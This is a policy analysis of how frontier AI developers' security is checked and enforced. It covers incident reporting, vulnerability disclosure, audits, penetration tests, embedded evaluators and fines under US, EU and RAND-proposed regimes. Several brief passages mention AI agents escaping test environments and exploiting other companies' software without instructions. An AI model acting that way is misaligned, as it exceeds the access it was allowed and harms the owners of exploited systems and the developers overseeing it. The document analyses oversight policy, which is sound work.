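A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to a regulator or to someone who wants to sue it. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over its claims about ChatGPT's safety. Those cases concern consumer protection, and no court has decided them, but an internal account of a safety failure could help the plaintiffs in a similar case. National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct some investigations so that they can keep the results confidential. An engineer whose report goes through a lawyer first may write less frankly about what went wrong.

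Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommended expanding "limited use" protections. If a frontier developer volunteered information about an unauthorised activity, these protections would restrict how the authorities could use that information in later enforcement against the developer. The rapid review also recommends that the government explore such protections (Recommendation 4). The prime minister's announcement didn't mention them, but they may still appear in the legislation.

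The case for legally protecting companies that report incidents is strongest for near-misses. If an agent finds a way out of its test environment and staff stop it in time, outsiders may never find out. Other developers could use a report to close the same gap, but the company gains little by reporting, so even a modest legal risk may keep it silent.

The case against legally protecting companies that report incidents is strongest when an incident has already caused harm. A careless company could report quickly to protect itself, and the victim might then struggle to hold it responsible. Protection is also less necessary where reporting is compulsory, because the law already gives companies a reason to report. Protection that only limits regulators doesn't stop private lawsuits, so companies may still hesitate to report.

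A sensible compromise would protect the report but not the underlying facts. The regulator could not use a company's written explanation to punish it, but could still rely on server logs or evidence from the victim. A company would lose the protection if it reported late, left out important facts or knew about the danger and ignored it. Near-misses could receive fuller protection, since there is no victim whose claim it would weaken. Companies would still have some reasons to stay silent, but reporting promptly would not give them immunity.

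### Disclosing vulnerabilities

Companies can sometimes learn about a weakness before anyone exploits it. In ordinary software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and both publish the details after an agreed period. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto propose applying this kind of disclosure policy to AI, partly because many organisations that adopt AI are unaware of its weaknesses. The UK government's Code requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy.

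The process needs some changes for AI. A researcher may find a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, so telling one developer is not enough. A developer may also have no complete fix by the publication date. It can then limit what the model has access to and warn its customers, and the researcher can describe the type of attack without publishing a working prompt.

AI agents have also begun to find flaws in other companies' software, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in. Under the American practices, developers should patch or report any vulnerability an agent has exploited, because other users of the same software remain exposed until its maker knows about the flaw.

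Current law may not require the software's maker to pass on such a report quickly. The Cyber Resilience Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. An agent that breaks out of a test without instructions may not be a malicious actor, and the developer running the test didn't intend the break-in. The maker could therefore argue that the 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't apply, even though a criminal could use the same flaw the next day. Legislators could close this gap by counting any unauthorised exploitation, whether or not a person intended it.

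## How compliance is verified

Incident reports tell a regulator only about failures that a company has noticed and disclosed. To learn whether a company is well protected before anything goes wrong, somebody has to check. There are eight main ways to do so, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Method | What the checker sees | What can stay hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed statement | Everything behind the statement, including honest mistakes | A few days of the company's time |
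| Document review | Policies, plans and records | Measures that exist only on paper | Days or weeks of reading |
| Automated scan | Machines that respond to outside requests | Internal systems, stored data, staff habits | From a few hundred dollars a year for an online shop |
| Third-party audit | Settings, interviews and samples of records | Anything outside the agreed scope or the sample | Weeks of specialists' fees |
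| Government inspection | The same, plus whatever the law lets inspectors demand | What happens between visits | Public staff and disruption to the company |
| Penetration test | Whether particular attacks work | Weaknesses the testers did not try | Weeks of skilled work and some risk to live systems |
| Permanent access | Daily work as it happens | Excluded subjects, and whatever a small team has no time to read | Full-time experts |
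| Whistleblower report | What an employee knows | What employees do not know or are afraid to report | Little, apart from investigating mistaken reports |

The order is only rough, because the methods can uncover different problems. A penetration test may reveal an open route to the model weights, and an interview may reveal that nobody has read the security alerts for a month.

### Signed statements

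The US Department of Defense used to let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity clause. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) compared contractors' actual security with the requirements. The auditors selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17 for reasons such as an expired contract or no sensitive data on the firm's own network. They assessed the other nine and returned to one firm from an earlier audit. The results on security controls cover only nine of these ten firms, because the auditors discussed only a leak of classified information at the tenth.

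Seven of the nine allowed weak passwords, six were slow to fix known flaws, and six did not protect sensitive files on removable media. According to the detailed findings, none used multifactor authentication on every workstation, although the summary reports seven such failures.

The sample was small and not random, so it cannot show what share of all contractors fell short. The individual cases are more informative. One contractor locked an account after three wrong passwords, so it could honestly have said that it limited failed logins. But it allowed three more guesses every 25 minutes, which gives an attacker about 170 guesses a day indefinitely.

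Some officials doubted that their contracts allowed them to inspect a contractor's network. A law or contract that imposes a security duty should therefore also give someone the right to check compliance. The AI provisions in India's draft guidelines for telecom operators call for contractual audit rights, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

### Documents

Because the contractor with the lenient password limit had a written security plan, an official at the Missile Defense Agency believed the contractor complied fully. The auditors found that only 18 of the more than 200 devices on its network were set up to produce activity reports.

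Document review is still useful because it is cheap enough to cover many organisations. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes a large example under HIPAA, the American law on health data. Officials sorted hospitals, pharmacies, insurers and similar organisations into categories, drew 166 at random and assigned 63 of them to a security review. Each had ten working days to upload its documents. Officials then marked each one from 1 (compliant) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt) on how it analysed the risks to patients' electronic data and, separately, on how it managed them.

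| Mark | Organisations, risk analysis | Organisations, risk management |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 21 | 28 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |

A mark of 1 or 2 meant broadly adequate work. Only nine of the 63 organisations reached this level for risk analysis, and four for risk management. The officials also reviewed 41 suppliers, such as billing companies. Healthcare Innovation's *OCR HIPAA Audit Report Highlights Risk Management Shortcomings* (2020) reports that 88% of the suppliers and 94% of the health organisations failed on risk management.

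Because the organisations were selected at random, these results are better evidence of a widespread problem than the defence audit. But the officials assessed paperwork, so a careful clinic with poor records could score lower than a careless one with a good consultant. Some organisations had copied their policies from a trade association's template, though a reader can at least recognise this kind of copying.

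An AI regulator can make document review more reliable by asking for records that machines produce in normal use. For example, a policy may give 12 people read access to the model weights, while the server's list of accounts contains 60 names. The list is also harder to alter before an inspection without leaving traces.

### Scans

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the automated scans that online shops must pass to accept cards. They built a fake shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They then hired six scanning services, fixed only the flaws each service required them to fix, and counted the detectable flaws that remained when the shop passed.

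| Scanner | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 3 (not approved by the industry) | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 (not approved by the industry) | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

Scanners 1 and 4 run on the same system, so one customer pays six times as much as another for the same scan. All six scanners missed a login page that sent passwords without encryption, and both of the planted SQL injection flaws. Several found serious flaws and passed the shop anyway. The researchers conclude in the body of the paper that five of the six broke the industry's scanning guidelines, but write in the abstract that all six did. Even the best scanner raised a false alarm over a harmless currency menu, and the researchers had to change working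 code to clear it.

The researchers also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real websites that take card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, since banks require one, but could not confirm it for each site. The tests date from 2019, and the scanners may have improved since.

The card industry tests scanning companies before approving them, yet approved companies still passed a shop with many security flaws. A company might scan strictly during its approval test and more leniently when a paying customer wants a certificate. Regulators could check for this by posing as customers, as Rahaman and colleagues did. Merchants can't easily check this themselves, because some scanning companies forbid publishing test results.

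For an AI developer, scans work best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether anyone can reach the weight server from the internet. They can't detect poisoned training data or a copy of the weights at a researcher's home.

### Auditors and inspectors

The Defense Department gradually stopped relying on contractors' own assurances about security. A 2020 rule required contracting officers to verify security, but it applied only to new contracts and those extended after 30 November 2020, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*. The office's special report *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) draws on audits and fraud investigations to describe recurring problems. In May 2025 the office still listed two recommendations from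 a 2019 audit as open.

Under the Department's current scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the method of verification depends on how sensitive the information is. Contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves. Many others need an accredited outside assessor, and government assessors examine those in the most sensitive programmes. An outside assessment is valid for three years, and a senior official at the firm must affirm each year that the firm still complies. So the Department still relies on signed statements between assessments, although a firm that knows an assessor will return has more reason to make them accurate.

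An auditor's main advantage over a document reviewer is being able to compare a rule with what people do. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every copy of its weights. Its log shows 1,000 copies in a year, ten of them without proper approval. An auditor who checks 20 copies at random has about an 82% chance of missing all ten. Software that compares the whole log with the list of approvals would find all ten within minutes.

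Government inspectors can do the same work with legal powers, such as the right to arrive unannounced, and the company does not choose or pay them. They cannot visit every company, so some regulators use reports to decide where to go. Mitch and colleagues describe how the American nuclear regulator collects performance figures from licensees and concentrates inspections on those with repeated or serious problems. Inspectors often advise companies as well as checking them, which helps small firms that have no security specialist. However, an inspector who helped design a defence may be slow to criticise it later.

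### Why a passed test proves little

In a penetration test, testers attack the system with permission. They might try to steal a dummy file stored beside the weights or make an AI agent leave its permitted machines. If they succeed, the company knows it has a weakness, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret.

Suppose testers make 30 independent attempts against a system, each with the same chance of success, and all fail. If that chance were 10%, all 30 would fail only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042), so the test rules out success rates above about 10% with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a 5% success rate, because all 30 attempts would then fail about one time in five.

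As a shortcut, one can divide three by the number of failed attempts:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Even the last result does not rule out an attack that works once in a thousand attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can automate them.

These figures also overstate security, because real attackers don't choose their methods at random from those the testers tried. If the testers tried 30 versions of one trick, they may have learned little more than they would from a single attempt. A real attacker looks for the weakest route, learns from each failure and may continue for months after the testing ends. The attacker may also bribe an employee, which testers cannot lawfully do.

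Companies can make a security test more informative by telling testers what a spy would already know, so that the testers don't spend time discovering it. They can also have testers assume that one defence has failed, for instance by giving them an ordinary employee's password. The test report should state which attacks the testers tried, how often and with what access, because "passed" alone doesn't show whether the testing took an afternoon or six months.

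Under agreements made in 2024, the US AI Safety Institute gained access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Testing a model can show what it can do and how well it resists manipulation, but not whether a thief could copy the weights from the company's server.

### Evaluators who stay

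In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which inspectors are permanently based in the largest banks.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. In October it gave six employees of METR, the non-profit that had investigated OpenAI's agents, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

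- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.
- METR, in the third tier, has access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those of the second.

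METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than those under discussion earlier that week, when Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. OpenAI had promised its own version but not yet put it in place when UA.News described the METR arrangement in October.

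Permanent access could catch problems that an annual audit would miss. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff decided to let a test continue after an alert. An evaluator on site could have asked about the decision that week, while there was still time to stop the test, whereas an auditor arriving the next spring could only have read about it.

However, six people can read only a small part of what a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Still, the investigation at OpenAI took only 18 working days of researchers' time, which METR's six employees at Anthropic could match every three days if they work there full time. The larger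 limitation is that the arrangement is voluntary, so a company could withdraw access when it becomes inconvenient.

Employees already have such access, and some of them know things that no evaluator would think to ask about. Under RAND's hypothetical SAFE-AI regime, they could confidentially tell the regulator about missing controls or falsified reports. A tip could trigger an inspection, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. Confidentiality is harder to guarantee when good security limits access to a few people. If only 12 people can reach the weights, a complaint about how those people handle the weights likely came from one of them. The regulator could protect that person by raising the issue during a routine inspection that covers many other subjects.

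### One developer under SAFE-AI

SAFE-AI combines most of these methods. Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 50,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training run will take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would go through five steps:

1. Registration. It reports the estimated compute, the type of model and the source of its computing power through a secure portal.
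2. Tier. The estimate is above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the regulator places the developer in the highest tier.
3. Security plan. The developer looks for weaknesses in its systems, infrastructure, staff practices and suppliers. It then explains how it will carry out the required measures and keep sophisticated foreign states away from the weights.
4. Approval and inspection. The regulator's staff review the plan and visit the company. They examine the buildings and access controls, interview engineers and executives, and have employees walk them through training and incident response.
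5. Continuing checks. The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours, submits regular network scans, and sends a quarterly summary of lesser incidents and response times. It also undergoes repeated audits and penetration tests by government experts.

The first step is easy to abuse if the regulator accepts the estimate without checking it. A developer that declared only 25,000 of its 50,000 chips would report about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and be placed in the middle tier, with yearly audits and no duty to plan for attacks by foreign states. The regulator could compare the figure with the cloud provider's bills or the data centre's electricity use, where half the chips would be much harder to hide.

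During the visit in the fourth step, inspectors may find that a good plan no longer matches practice. For example, a plan might require two approvals for every copy of the weights, but an inspector who asks to see the settings finds that one manager can approve copies alone at weekends, because colleagues complained about being woken up. The plan was accurate when it was written, but the settings have since changed.

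Quarterly figures can also mislead. A company that takes two days on average to detect an intrusion looks worse than one that reports no intrusions, although the second company may not be monitoring for them. The regulator could plant harmless test signals in both networks and measure how long each company takes to notice them.

A law based on SAFE-AI should require the developer to get approval before it starts training, but it should set the regulator a deadline. If approval took six months, it would take almost twice as long as the training.

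### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show, through a conformity assessment, that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. From December 2027, the provider of a recruitment tool will carry out this assessment itself. It will check its quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirm that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It will then sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product. This is close to attestation, although the provider must keep the documents for the authorities to examine.

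Some systems need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. Systems built into products such as medical devices follow the product's own assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body. Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent official specifications. Otherwise, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management and documentation, and can run its own tests. The certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

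A harmonised standard can make either kind of assessment easier. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. Without a standard, the provider would have to argue from the wording of the law that its measures are good enough. An authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that a particular system falls short.

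The first such standard under the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, which the Commission cited on 14 October 2026. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, this voluntary standard describes how to set up and maintain a quality management system, including monitoring after the sale. A provider that follows it can presume that its management procedures meet the Act's requirements, but not that its system resists attack, because the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. For the same reason, a maker of face-recognition software could not avoid assessment by a notified body by applying EN 18286 alone.

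National authorities can investigate AI systems once they are on the market. Italy has given this job to its National Cybersecurity Agency, which should make it easier to find inspectors who understand attacks as well as documentation.

The Commission's AI Office checks general-purpose models separately. It can request documents and information from the developer. If the responses are not enough to judge compliance, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand technical access, including to source code. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and sent information requests that month. These requests are a limited check because the developer writes the answers, but a false or incomplete answer gives the Office something specific to investigate.

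### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

When Illinois' annual audits begin in 2028, they will mainly check whether frontier developers comply with their own published frameworks, so the results will depend on how each framework is worded. Almost any arrangement would satisfy a promise to "limit access to model weights". An auditor could check a more specific promise, such as that no more than 40 people can read the weights and two must approve each copy. Regulators could therefore specify which promises must include a number or a named measure.

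California's AB 1405 provides for a state register where AI auditors enrol and the public can report their misconduct. Customers could then find out about complaints before hiring one, but enrolment doesn't prove that an auditor can recognise a badly protected key server. Testing that skill would require an examination or a trial audit of a system with planted flaws.

The auditors also need to agree on what to look for. The international standard ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, may help because it gives guidance on threats such as data manipulation and model theft throughout a system's life. But two auditors could follow this guidance and still disagree about whether a company has done enough.

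### Who can be trusted to look

Most outside auditors work for the company they examine, which can replace them the next year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR comes closer to meeting that standard, but Anthropic still chose it.

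A regulator could reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient by assigning them from an approved list and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Companies could then no longer reward leniency. An assigned auditor might need a month to understand a company's systems, so the regulator should let the same team return for several years before replacing it.

People qualified to check compliance are scarce even in established fields. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, yet Mitch and colleagues report that the office enforcing it had only 60 investigators at one point. The government's programme for approving cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services without approval. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to check. Assigning 12 auditors to each of ten developers would take only 120 people, but they would need to understand both AI training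 and the methods of foreign intelligence services. Many people with those skills already work for the developers, which can probably pay more than a regulator. Governments could borrow specialists from their own security agencies, as SAFE-AI does for penetration tests.

Each auditor is also another person who might steal sensitive material or lose a laptop. Auditors collect network diagrams, lists of staff with access, and descriptions of flaws the company has not yet fixed. A spy who obtained these records could skip months of preparation. The risk is real, although developers sometimes use it as an excuse to show auditors less. It is greater if a single firm audits several developers and stores their files together.

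Auditors rarely need a model's weights. They can inspect the settings, logs and locks that protect the weights, and watch an employee try to make a copy that the controls should block. Under the AI Act, notified bodies can likewise demand access to a model's parameters only when other reasonable means have failed. Auditors can also work on the developer's machines in its building and leave their notes there. Anthropic partly follows this practice with METR by supplying the laptops.

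Having evaluators work on the developer's laptops makes theft harder, but it may also let the developer see which files they open and prepare answers about the problems they are investigating. An evaluator who suspects the security team would not want that team to read their search history. The developer could have a separate group monitor the laptops and alert the security team only if someone tries to move data out.

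Published audit findings should not reveal how to exploit the weaknesses they describe. In its 2019 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General replaced contractors' names with letters and blacked out some details of their weaknesses, but still reported how often each control failed. A regulator of AI developers could keep the full report confidential, give the company a fixed time to repair the flaws, and then publish what the auditors checked, what they could not check and which problems remain.

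## Penalties and other means of enforcement

When auditors find a serious weakness, the regulator usually wants the company to repair it before anyone discusses a fine. Mitch and colleagues found that the American regimes they studied used punishment sparingly and mostly reserved it for serious, repeated or wilfully negligent violations. They divide the available sanctions into three types:

- Penalties, which are mostly civil fines. In extreme cases people can go to prison, for instance for deliberately mishandling classified information.
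- Loss of a privilege. The American nuclear regulator can revoke an operator's licence, and a cloud company that stops meeting FedRAMP's requirements can lose its federal authorisation.
- Publicity. The US health department has a website, often called the "wall of shame", that lists breaches affecting more than 500 people.

Each type of enforcement works better on some companies than on others. A nuclear operator can't run its plant without a licence, but a software company that earns 1% of its revenue from the government can give up that work rather than comply. Publicity hurts a company most when its customers care about security and can easily switch to a competitor.

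### From a corrective plan to a suspension

SAFE-AI, the RAND study's hypothetical regime of mandatory standards, would start enforcement with a corrective plan. Suppose inspectors tell a developer that one manager, acting alone, can copy the model weights, and that some of its security documents are out of date. If the regulator rates the first problem critical and the second moderate, the study's suggested limits would give the developer 30 days from that notice to fix the first and 90 days to fix the second. Officials would check progress every month and could adjust the timetable. A developer that completed the plan would return to good standing without a penalty.

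If the developer fails to carry out the plan, the regulator can fine it. For repeated or severe violations, it can also halt the training or deployment of frontier models until the developer solves the problem. It can name the company in an annual "blacklist" as well. The study suggests these fines:

| Violation | Examples | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documentation, late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 for each infraction |
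| Significant | Repeated failure to put core controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failures, wilful negligence, compromised sensitive systems | At least $10 million, plus a daily amount such as $5 million until the company fixes the problem |

Total fines would be capped, for example at 2% of annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the cap would be $400 million, which fines for a critical violation would reach after 78 days of daily fines. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the cap would be $10 million, so the initial fine would reach it and daily fines would add nothing. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue would owe nothing. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum dollar amount for the cap.

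If a corrective plan always lets a company fix faults without penalty after an inspection, the company can save money by leaving out a control until someone notices. Companies should have a grace period for honest mistakes, but a regulator should be able to fine a deliberate omission immediately. Thirty days is also a long time to leave weights exposed, so the regulator may need to order a temporary measure, such as disconnecting a server, on the first day.

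Suspension can be expensive. If a developer rents 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a halt costs $2.4 million a day in idle chips. Stopping a training run also does not protect finished weights on another server, and withdrawing a model from sale may harm a hospital that relies on it. The regulator should therefore suspend the activity that creates the danger, which may be work in a single test environment.

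### The sanctions now in law

The EU can impose much larger fines than the American states. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines for developers of general-purpose models, and Article 99 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, among other things. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists the main levels of fines under Article 99. The highest, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, is for prohibited uses of AI, not for weak security.

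In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) set out the penalties for large frontier developers. New York's list of punishable failures, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* reproduces, closely matches California's.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Conduct it punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
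| EU AI Act, Article 99 (high-risk systems, from December 2027 or later) | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information | Breach of the provider's duties; false or incomplete answers |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Intentional or negligent breaches; misleading answers; refusal of access or of measures the Commission requests |
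| California's SB 53 | Attorney General, through a lawsuit | $1 million per violation | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attorney General, through a lawsuit | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same four kinds of failure |

Large companies in the EU face the higher of the two amounts. Under Article 99, small and medium-sized companies face the lower one, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" for the fines in the table, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 101 has no such exception, so a start-up with no turnover could owe up to €15 million if it fails to protect a powerful general-purpose model.

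Article 99 sets a lower maximum fine for misleading the authority than for the breach the lie might conceal. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for inadequate security but only €20 million for misleading the authority about it. A provider that expects the lie to work may take the risk. Article 101 sets the same maximum for both, which gives developers less reason to lie.

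The Commission must tell a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine under Article 101. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no comparable power to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

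SB 53 is also unclear about how to count violations. Suppose a developer's framework promises two approvals for every copy of its weights, and staff make 20 copies with only one approval each. A court could find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 20 violations, with a combined maximum of $20 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

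Both states considered much higher fines. California's legislators reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's original figures were $10 million and $30 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

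Lawyers disagree about how much the remaining fines matter. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls California's $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance, while the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the similar penalties in New York "modest". "Modest" is more accurate for the companies concerned, because each had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that.

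### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will adopt a control if the expected fine for omitting it exceeds the saving. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For example, a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $20 billion might save $20 million a year by leaving out a control. It would adopt the control if the expected fine were more than $20 million a year.

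A fine capped at $1 million can't deter this company, which would still be $19 million a year better off if it paid the fine every year. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, so the omission would stop being profitable once the yearly chance of the fine exceeded about 3.3% ($20 million saved ÷ $600 million).

The next table shows what several maximum fines would be for the same company. The SB 1047 fine is based on an assumed $500 million spent on computing power to train the company's model.

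| Maximum fine | Amount | Yearly chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act before the cut, one later violation | $30 million | About 67% |
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | 40% |
| RAND's example of a cap | $400 million | 5% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | About 3.3% |

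These chances are minimums, because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the Commission fined the company $60 million instead of $600 million, the chance would have to exceed 33%. A regulator that has the power to impose large fines still needs enough staff to find violations and must be willing to use that power.

The calculation leaves out the company's other losses, such as lawsuits, cancelled contracts and a damaged reputation. If discovery of the omission also cost the company $400 million in lost business, the omission would become unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeded about 5%, even with California's $1 million fine. Publishing violations may therefore deter such a company more than the fine does. This depends on customers leaving, and they may stay if only a few developers sell comparable models.

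The calculation also omits factors that make deterrence harder. A manager who expects to leave within two years may care little about a fine in the fifth year. A start-up close to bankruptcy may ignore a fine it could never pay. A developer may value a month's lead over its rivals at far more than $20 million. Requiring these companies to get approval before they train a model may work better than threatening to punish them afterwards.

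### Lost contracts and false claims

Governments can enforce security requirements on their suppliers through contracts. Under SecureAI, RAND's proposed authorisation scheme for federal suppliers, a developer that failed to fix a weakness could lose the right to take on new federal work, and then lose its authorisation entirely. The scheme's office could also warn other agencies that use the developer's models. The threat of losing federal work is less convincing when an agency has no substitute for the developer's model, so agencies that want to use that threat should keep a second supplier ready.

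A supplier that lies about its security can face financial penalties as well as the loss of its contract. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private citizens, often employees of the company, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

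In March 2025, the Department of Justice announced that the defence contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. The company had reported a score of 104 for its security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but the company did not correct it until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

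The case concerned the company's claims about its security, so the government did not have to wait for a theft. Such cases give signed statements more force, especially when employees know that a statement is false. But the Act covers only false claims made "knowingly", which includes reckless disregard for the truth but not honest mistakes. The contractor with the lenient password limit in the 2019 defence audit might have escaped liability if it sincerely believed that it met the rule. The Act also does not cover a developer that never seeks federal money.

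### Reasonable effort and good faith

Comiter proposed requiring companies to make "reasonable efforts" to protect AI systems from attack. No company can prevent every attack, so a law that punished companies for every successful one would also punish careful companies. Reasonable efforts would include the steps in Comiter's compliance programme, from the suitability test to the response plan. Regulators would explain these expectations and the consequences of ignoring them in advance. After an attack, a company that had carried out its suitability test in good faith could be treated more leniently than one that had skipped it.

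Some current laws contain similar ideas. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it must consider commitments the developer made in a code of practice. *EU AI Act Penalties Enforcement*, a private guide to Article 99, lists nine factors that affect the size of a fine, including the company's existing security measures, its cooperation, whether it reported the breach itself and what it did to limit the harm.

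SB 53's protection for good faith is narrower. It excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, and it does not cover breaches of the developer's own framework. A developer that sincerely believed its staff were following the two-approval rule might escape a penalty for saying so, but could still be penalized for copies that staff made without a second approval.

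Some people propose a safe harbour, a promise that companies will avoid some or all penalties if they meet a stated standard. Supporters argue that companies will invest more if they know how much security is enough. For example, a developer has a stronger reason to spend $30 million on a secure key server if doing so also protects it from a fine. Companies may also be more open with a regulator if they don't expect it to punish every fault it finds.

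Opponents fear that a safe harbour would protect developers for having written security policies, even if they don't follow them. Suppose two developers adopt identical policies requiring staff to examine serious alerts within 30 minutes. One meets the deadline for 95% of alerts, while the other leaves alerts unread for weeks. If a certificate based on the written policy is enough to qualify, both receive the same protection.

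American health-data law offers a partial solution. Since 2021, when deciding on penalties, the regulator has had to consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months, so a hospital cannot earn leniency by adopting a policy after a breach. An AI law could likewise require evidence from ordinary operation, such as access logs, alert response times and records of repairs.

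Reducing the fine for a company that followed the standard is safer than granting it complete immunity, because the regulator can still respond if the company ignored an obvious danger the standard did not mention. The company should have to repair the weakness in every case, even if good faith makes it less blameworthy, because exposed weights remain just as easy to steal.

### What limits the enforcer

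The American health-data regulator can impose fines but has too few investigators. Between 2010 and 2023, its investigative staff fell by 30%, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. If 60 investigators each completed ten cases a year, chosen at random from a million organisations, each organisation would have a 0.06% chance of being investigated in any year. The fine would have to exceed $33 million to deter a clinic from saving $20,000 by omitting a control, and a fine that large would close most clinics. Investigators improve these odds by following up complaints and breach reports, but careless organisations that have not yet had a visible breach are still unlikely to be investigated.

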